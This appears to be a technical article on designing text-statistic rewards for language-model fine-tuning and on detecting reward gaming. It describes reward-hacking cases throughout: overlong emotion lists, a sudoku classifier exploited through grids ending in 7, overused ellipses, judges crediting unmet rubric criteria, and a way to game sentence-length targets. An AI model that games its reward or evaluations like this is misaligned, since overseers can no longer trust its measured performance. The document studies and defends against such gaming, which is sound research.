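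The reciprocal of perplexity barely changes among bad texts, so it gives a model little incentive to move away from gibberish when the reward has other parts. If a developer adds it to a style score with equal weight, a gain of 0.01 in style outweighs an improvement in perplexity from 2,000 to 200. GRPO's rescaling would enlarge these differences if the reciprocal were the whole reward, but not if the reward also includes a style score that varies much more.

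At low perplexities, the reciprocal strongly favours loops. The sentence repeated ten times in the earlier example had a perplexity of 1.5, so its reward is 0.67, about 13 times that of a text with a perplexity of 20. A developer who wants a reciprocal could instead apply it to the logarithmic distance from a target perplexity. With a target of 20, the formula 1 ÷ (1 + |ln(perplexity) − ln(20)|) gives 1 at the target, 0.18 at a perplexity of 2,000 and 0.28 for the loop.

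### A penalty for listing too many emotions

Reciprocals are better suited to limiting a quantity whose correct value is known. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a short video. People had labelled each video with a set of correct emotions. *AffectGPT-RL*, a later version of the study, repeats the main tests.

The basic reward groups related words before comparing the model's list with the correct one. "Happy", "happier" and "joyful" all count as one emotion. The program then calculates an F-score, as ROUGE does for words, and averages it over five ways of grouping emotions.

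Suppose the correct emotions are happiness and surprise. A model that answers "happy" scores 0.67, because its one answer is right but it missed surprise. A model that answers "happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" also scores 0.67 if all four words fall into one group. Extra synonyms don't lower the score, and naming more words can raise the chance of a match, which is how Lian and colleagues explain their model's long lists.

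They tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties. Each equals 1 until the model names more emotion words than the correct list contains. After that, the penalties are:

- strict: 1 ÷ (number of extra words + 1)
- medium: correct number ÷ number named
- loose: log(correct number) ÷ log(number named)

For a video with three correct emotions, they work out as follows:

| Words named | Strict | Medium | Loose |
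|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

A penalty can also discourage a useful answer. If the model has named three distinct emotions, two of them correct, its score is 0.67. Adding the missing emotion as a fourth word would raise the basic score to 0.86. After the penalty, the reward would be 0.43 under the strict formula, 0.64 under the medium one and 0.68 under the loose one, so adding the correct word would increase the reward only under the loose formula.

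The loose penalty is the harshest of the three when a video has just one correct emotion. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so naming even two words reduces the whole reward to zero.

*AffectGPT-RL* reports these scores on 532 test videos:

| Penalty | One run | Mean of three runs | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | – | yes |
| Loose | 68.05 | 68.00 | no |
| Medium | 67.79 | 68.05 | no |
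| Strict | 67.60 | 67.74 | no |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point. The score without reinforcement learning was 62.52, so the models kept most of their gain. The scores with the loose and medium penalties differ by less than the variation between runs. Lian and colleagues prefer these two because the strict one led to what they call reward degradation. They had also removed the KL penalty, which they found was limiting performance, so the length penalties worked without it.

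This is fairly good evidence that a reciprocal penalty can stop a specific, known kind of gaming, but the study reports only whether each version's outputs were overlong, not how many words the models listed. The test score is also the measure the models trained on, so it can't show whether the shorter lists were more useful to readers. The method also needs the right number of emotions for each training video, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a text statistic such as the commas in an essay.

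### Reversing the push past a target

In its other sense, an inverse term changes sign when the model overshoots a target. A developer can reward increases up to the target and penalise any further increase.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, which compares the model's reply with a human reply by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

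They first trained models on the METEOR and intent rewards separately, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased, and they call the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best combination of the two rewards, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the individual proxy points because the two rewards are correlated. The right limit for one statistic can therefore change when a developer adds another.

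They then compared five kinds of training:

| Version | What training tries to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | raise a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| Fixed-weight target | minimise the squared distance of each reward from its target |
| Floor | stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its target |
| Cap | raise the rewards, with each at or below its target |
| Exact target | stay close to the starting model, with each reward equal to its target |

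The floor and exact-target versions adjust the weight of each reward during training. The weight rises when the reward's average is below its target and falls when the average is above it. In the floor version, the weight stays between 0 and 1, so training can stop pushing the reward up but never pushes it down. In the exact-target version, the weight can fall as low as −1, and a negative weight trains the model to lower the reward.

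These targets apply to averages over many replies, as do the distribution-level targets in the previous section, so individual replies can still vary.

The exact-target version had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of the floor version. Moskovitz and colleagues think this may be because the floor version kept drifting above the target for intent. When they trained for three times as long, the exact-target version was also more stable than ordinary training.

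The cap version kept both rewards below their limits but did worse than the floor and exact-target versions. Its objective pushes a reward up while also holding it down. The weights, which change during training, can swing back and forth instead of settling, and Moskovitz and colleagues blame this instability for the poor result. The result may be due more to their way of enforcing caps than to capped rewards in general, because a score that simply stops rising at 1 doesn't involve changing weights.

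The choice of target also mattered. With targets 10 percent too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With targets 10 percent too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also gave a worse result. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search program that adjusts the targets during a single run. It saved computation but still required repeated measurements of the evaluation score, and it sometimes settled on a suboptimal target.

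Their evaluation score is itself an average of text statistics. Half of it comes from three measures of word overlap, including BLEU and ROUGE-2, and half from measures of variety and length. They chose these measures so that the score would fall when training went too far, and they say they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment shows that the method can keep rewards near chosen values and that this helps on other automatic measures, but not that people would prefer the replies.

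*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It again finds the turning point by training without a KL penalty and comparing the reward with scores from a separate evaluation model. Copying targets from human writing avoids this search, but a model's writing isn't necessarily best at the human average.

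### Reversing the whole reward

A developer might also train a second model with the reward reversed, as a control. Suppose readers find that a model trained to write shorter sentences writes worse than before. If a model trained to write longer sentences gets worse by a similar amount, strong pressure on sentence length is probably harmful in either direction. If the second model improves, the original reward was pushing sentence length in the wrong direction.

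Reversing the reward makes sense as a control for a single statistic but is harder to interpret for a target profile. In the three-statistic reward from the first section, the sentence-length score falls to zero when the average is 16 words away from the target of 17, so the reversed reward is highest for averages of one word or of 33 words and above. A model trained on it would learn to avoid the human average in whichever direction training happened to find, so the result would not be a stylistic opposite.

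Deliberate controls of this kind are hard to find in published work on text statistics, but a programming error produced something close to one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. During training, people compared the continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative.

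A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their explanation makes sense if the reversed reward already included the penalty. The three cases are:

- intended: reward − β × KL divergence
- whole expression reversed: −reward + β × KL divergence
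- KL term reversed again: −reward − β × KL divergence

Reversing the whole expression would have rewarded the model for moving away from ordinary language, but the extra reversal turned the KL term back into a penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language while it was trained toward whatever people rated lowest, and it soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished.

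They also print samples from a model trained on a mock sentiment reward with the correct sign but no KL penalty. The text is nonsense: one continuation begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and carries on in that way. In the sign-flip accident, the text was fluent but its content was as bad as possible. A fluency constraint can preserve ordinary language, but it does not correct a reward that points in the wrong direction.

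The accident wasn't a controlled experiment, and both models are far weaker than current ones. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the model's strength, and a stronger model would have more ways to write fluently in the wrong direction.

### A profile combined with a judge

Li and colleagues' experiment from October 2026 is the closest test of the kind of target profile described at the start. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to read about 2,500 words of a story by a published author and write roughly the next 300.

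In the main version, the reward came from a larger language model that scored each continuation against a rubric. Li and colleagues had built the rubric by searching for criteria on which human passages scored higher than machine-written ones. They then trained another version with a surface score, computed by a program from twelve text statistics.

For each statistic, the program measures how far the continuation is from the passage that the author actually wrote, in standard deviations of human writing. The score for that statistic is:

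- within one standard deviation: 1
- from one to four: a straight-line fall to a minimum value
- beyond four: the minimum value

The program averages the twelve results to get the surface score, then multiplies that by the judge's score to get the reward. If the minimum is 0, a statistic that is 2.5 standard deviations off scores 0.5.

This design avoids two weaknesses of a simple target. The flat top gives the model no extra reward for matching a value exactly. And because each story has its own targets, the reward doesn't push every passage towards the same average sentence length. But the model can't see the author's continuation, so it has to guess the right style from the preceding text.

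The table compares the author's passages with the model's output at each stage. A word counts as used once if it occurs only once in its passage. The judge scores come from GPT-5.6, which wasn't used as the judge in training. Human writing scores 10 on its scale.

| Statistic | Human | Before training | Judge only | Judge and surface score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
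| Mean sentence length | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Spread of sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Mean word length | 4.28 | 4.31 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| Share of words with 7 or more letters | 16% | 17% | 13% | 14% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Share of words used once | 44% | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| Commas per 100 words | 7.74 | 8.33 | 6.12 | 6.73 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
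| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Share of dialogue | 33% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Surface score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Judge's score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training with the judge alone greatly improved the judge's score but raised sentence length from 13 words to 27, past the human average. This happened even though the reward had no separate term for long sentences. Adding the surface score removed about three-quarters of the excess. It also brought semicolons almost exactly to the human rate and restored most of the missing paragraphs, while the judge's score stayed at 8.2.

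Other features changed little. Dashes rose only from 0.14 to 0.20 per 100 words, and question and exclamation marks from 0.23 to 0.32, both still far below the human rates. The type-token ratio and the share of words used once moved slightly further from the human values.

The formula probably explains some of this. Human passages contain about 1.6 dashes per 300 words on average, and the number must vary a lot, so a passage with no dashes may often be within one standard deviation of the author's passage and lose nothing. Averaging also keeps the penalty for neglecting one statistic small. If eleven statistics get full marks and one gets zero, the surface score is still 0.92, and a 9 percent rise in the judge's score makes up for the loss.

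The overall surface score rose only slightly with training, from 0.68 to 0.71. A score of 1.00 requires a close match with one particular passage, so even a randomly chosen human passage would score only about 0.87 against another, assuming normally distributed statistics and a minimum score of 0. The trained model scored well below that, even though several of its averages were close to the human ones. It probably used the right number of semicolons overall but often put them in the wrong stories.

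The experiment shows that a lenient profile can correct some side effects of a strong judge with no measured drawback. Li and colleagues call it a small study, and they did not train a version on the surface score alone, so it doesn't test how the profile would work without a judge. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the judge-trained model's stories to the untrained model's by 19 to 1, but they report no such comparison for the version with the surface score. The unchanged 8.2 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because judges are unreliable on these surface features.

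The flat top and the individual targets don't stop a model from gaming the counts either. A passage that alternates between four-word fragments and 30-word run-on sentences has a mean sentence length of 17 and a standard deviation of 13. Both are close to the human averages of 17.08 and 12.58, so the passage might get full marks for sentence length and its variation on the surface score, and the judge would have to penalize it.

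## How can gaming be detected?

Developers can detect gaming by measuring something that the reward leaves out. Counts of repetition, length and unusual words are easy to compute and catch many crude failures, but noticing that a text no longer makes sense requires a person or a capable model. Every check also loses some of its value when developers use it repeatedly to choose between models.

### Why the training curve doesn't show it

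The usual training curve plots the average proxy reward, which rises when the text improves and also when the model finds a trick.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* how misleading a high reward can be. They chose sudoku because a program can check exactly whether a finished grid is valid. A small network received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to write the rest. Its reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids labelled valid or invalid. The researchers deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids (0.05 percent of the total) as valid. These 500 were the only grids in the collection that ended in 7.

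The classifier labelled 99.3 percent of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. When the network trained on the classifier's score, its reward rose above 0.8, but about 85 percent of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15 percent were valid. A network trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7 percent of the time.

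That flaw was planted, but a natural one had a similar effect on translation. Experts marked errors in a set of translations but left 98.3 percent of the ellipses unmarked. A reward model trained on these marks learned to favour ellipses, and training a translation model with this reward put ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations, despite a KL penalty. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the model trained only on human translations.

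Text statistics have no labels to get wrong, but training amplifies whatever they overrate in the same way.

### Counting what the reward leaves out

The easiest check is to compute statistics that aren't in the reward and compare them with the starting model's. Counting ellipses would have exposed the translation model at once. But in other runs, Pang and colleagues found that the overused item was "conduct" or "in accordance with", which nobody would have thought to count. A program can instead compare the frequency of every word and short phrase before and after training, then list the largest increases. The list would probably have included the "All rights reserved." that turned up in simplified abstracts. It doesn't separate intended changes from unwanted ones, so someone still has to read it.

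Repetition and length are worth measuring separately because models often exploit them. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEURT, a learned quality metric. For long source texts, translations in which over 40 percent of three-word sequences were repeats averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7, while those with under 20 percent averaged 42.3, so the reward did not discourage repetition. In another experiment, a summariser rewarded for faithfulness to its sources ended up writing summaries of one or two tokens more than 90 percent of the time, which a length counter would catch immediately.

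Repetition counts also cover a weakness of perplexity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, made nonsense by joining common four-word sequences at random, then compared it with Wikipedia paragraphs:

| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 25.6 | 1.9% |
| Nonsense from the 10 commonest sequences | 4.5 | 53.9% |
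| Nonsense from the 50 commonest | 11.6 | 19.9% |
| Nonsense from the 100 commonest | 18.2 | 12.0% |

All three kinds of nonsense have lower perplexity than the encyclopedia, which makes them look more fluent. The repetition count ranks them correctly, but its advantage shrinks as the pool of phrases grows. None of these counts would detect the shuffled passage from the first section.

### Scoring damaged text

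A developer can also damage good text in a known way and check whether the score falls. The test needs no human ratings, because the damaged copy is worse by construction, and it can be done before training starts. He et al. count a metric as failing if the damaged texts don't score lower on average than the originals. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both failed on texts that had been cut short. That fits the behaviour of the 2017 summariser trained on ROUGE-2, which often stopped mid-sentence.

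*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a simple test in which a model judge chooses between an original text and a damaged copy. The damage can be dropping the last sentences, reordering sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or adding repeated sentences, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. The test is more useful for checking a model judge than a target profile, because the profile's formula already gives the result of many such tests. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, picked the original in 81.5 percent of its English decisions, excluding ties, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63 percent of pairs. These figures are rough because the test used ten original texts per language.

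Newer judges miss a lot too. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on conversations scored from 1 to 10. Deliberate damage lowered the score in only 47 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the judge and on which model had written the damaged versions. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every violation of a required format. It was about 98 percent accurate at marking ordinary maths answers but caught only 49 to 68 percent of the damaged ones. Some of the damage may have been too slight to matter, but a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to what damage it will catch.

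Passing a test shows only that a judge can detect the kinds of damage the tester thought to try. The sudoku classifier would have done well on grids with random errors, and only a tester who happened to try endings in 7 would have found its flaw.

### Using a separate judge

A separate judge can find faults that nobody listed in advance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much a training judge and independent judges can disagree. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a training judge marked which rubric criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

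A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the model had just started earning credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Rejected at first | Rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
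| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the answers hadn't done. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. This share is probably an underestimate, since a rejection counted only if the panel was unanimous.

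A judge that applies the reward's own criteria can miss the same faults as the reward, even if it is a different and better model. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained medical model with the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so the model had learned to include more.

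It also helps to evaluate text with a model unrelated to the one being trained. He et al. found that GPT-2 small gave lower perplexity to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself (21.1) than to text from GPT-2 large (24.4). OPT-2.7B, an unrelated model, gave the fine-tuned copy's text a higher perplexity (24.2) than GPT-2 large's (17.2).

The panel can also be wrong, although it agreed with expert graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks.

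### Blind human reading

Pang and colleagues conclude that training on a learned reward calls for quality control or manual inspection. Readers should not know which model wrote which text, because someone who expects an improvement may see one. They can notice a fault without being told what to look for, as readers did in 2017 with the fragments that ROUGE rewarded.

Their main limitation is the number of texts they can read. If a fault affects a fixed share of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n texts is 1 − (1 − share)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, the numbers are:

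| Share of outputs with the fault | Texts to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of ten texts per model, the number rated in the study of simplified abstracts, has a 60 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 5 percent of outputs. A developer is more likely to catch such a fault by adding the highest-scoring outputs and those with the most unusual counts to a random sample. Readers also miss factual errors on subjects they don't know. If each person reads only two or three stories, nobody may notice that all the stories begin the same way.

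### Can gaming be predicted before training?

PoEM previews the result of training on a new reward without doing the training. It builds on the 20 small models that Hamidieh and colleagues trained, each on a different text statistic, such as mean sentence length or Flesch reading ease.

The method relies on the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Rearranged, it gives the reward that a trained model implies:

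reward = β × log(trained probability ÷ reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

If a new reward is 0.7 times one old reward plus 0.3 times another, the new model's log ratio should be the same mixture of the two old models' log ratios. PoEM estimates the mixture in four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the new reward.
2. Compute every trained model's log ratio for each response, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the scores.
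3. Test the fit on responses left out of the regression. The share of variation it explains is called coverage.
4. Write new text token by token, adding the weighted log ratios to the reference model's log probabilities.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared these previews with models they trained. For 32 mixtures of two to 16 statistics, the preview's gain in reward differed from the real gain by a median of 28 percent, or 19 percent if PoEM was given the true weights. The previews were less accurate for entirely new statistics. When each of the 20 statistics was predicted from the other 19, the previews reached a median of 55 percent of the real gain for the nine with coverage above 0.3, and 22 percent for the other 11.

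A developer could run all the earlier checks on the preview, and might spot a common side effect such as longer sentences. Whether the preview would reveal gaming is unknown, because Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested it on unintended effects. They point out that a rare exploit missing from the sampled responses could ruin the prediction without changing coverage. Their models also trained for only 28 steps, with a KL penalty. Kim and Seo's length reward improved answers for about 1,000 steps before it began to harm them, so a preview based on such short runs could look fine for a reward that fails later.

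### When to stop training

If gaming sets in late, stopping early avoids it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop that doesn't require measuring true quality. It treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions with an angle between them. At 0 degrees they rank all behaviours identically, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated. The developer supplies θ, the largest angle considered possible, and stops when:

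gain in proxy reward ÷ change in behaviour < sin(θ) × highest possible rate of gain

Training stops once the rate of gain falls below half its maximum when θ is 30 degrees, or below 87 percent of its maximum when θ is 60 degrees. Past that point, another step would lower at least one true reward within the permitted angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping so cautiously lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the problem.

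The guarantee depends on θ being large enough, which is hard to establish for text statistics. The angle depends on all possible behaviour, so close agreement on ordinary prose doesn't prove that it is small. The rule also measures behaviour by how often the model takes each action in each situation, and for a language model every partial text is a situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so a program could only approximate the calculation from samples.

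Developers save the model at intervals and keep the version that scores best on an independent measure. The proxy reward doesn't help them choose, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it peaked at or just before the last saved version, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

They also found a signal that is easier to compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But in the medical run with the better judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though the final model lost to the untrained one when the panel judged without a rubric. The gap can show when a model stops getting better at meeting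 the rubric, but not whether the rubric is any good.

### When the check becomes a target

Choosing the best of many saved models is a form of best-of-n sampling. If 20 saved models are equally good and the check has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 3.7 points above the average by luck alone. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes that advantage.

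New prompts don't help detect gaming if the check has a consistent bias. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used COMET, a learned metric, to pick one. Compared with ordinary output, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Several learned metrics related to COMET also rose, so using one of them for the final evaluation would have seemed to confirm the improvement. Selecting with a model judge similarly raised that judge's scores while COMET and chrF fell. Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found that it overstated the quality of translations it had helped select.

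When a developer adds a check to the reward, training immediately starts optimizing for it, as happened with the repetition penalties and other patches described earlier. The developer therefore needs at least one check that is not used in training or selection. A blind reading of fresh outputs works if it is done only once, after the choice of model is final. If the developer tries another version because of the result, the next evaluation needs new texts and preferably new readers.
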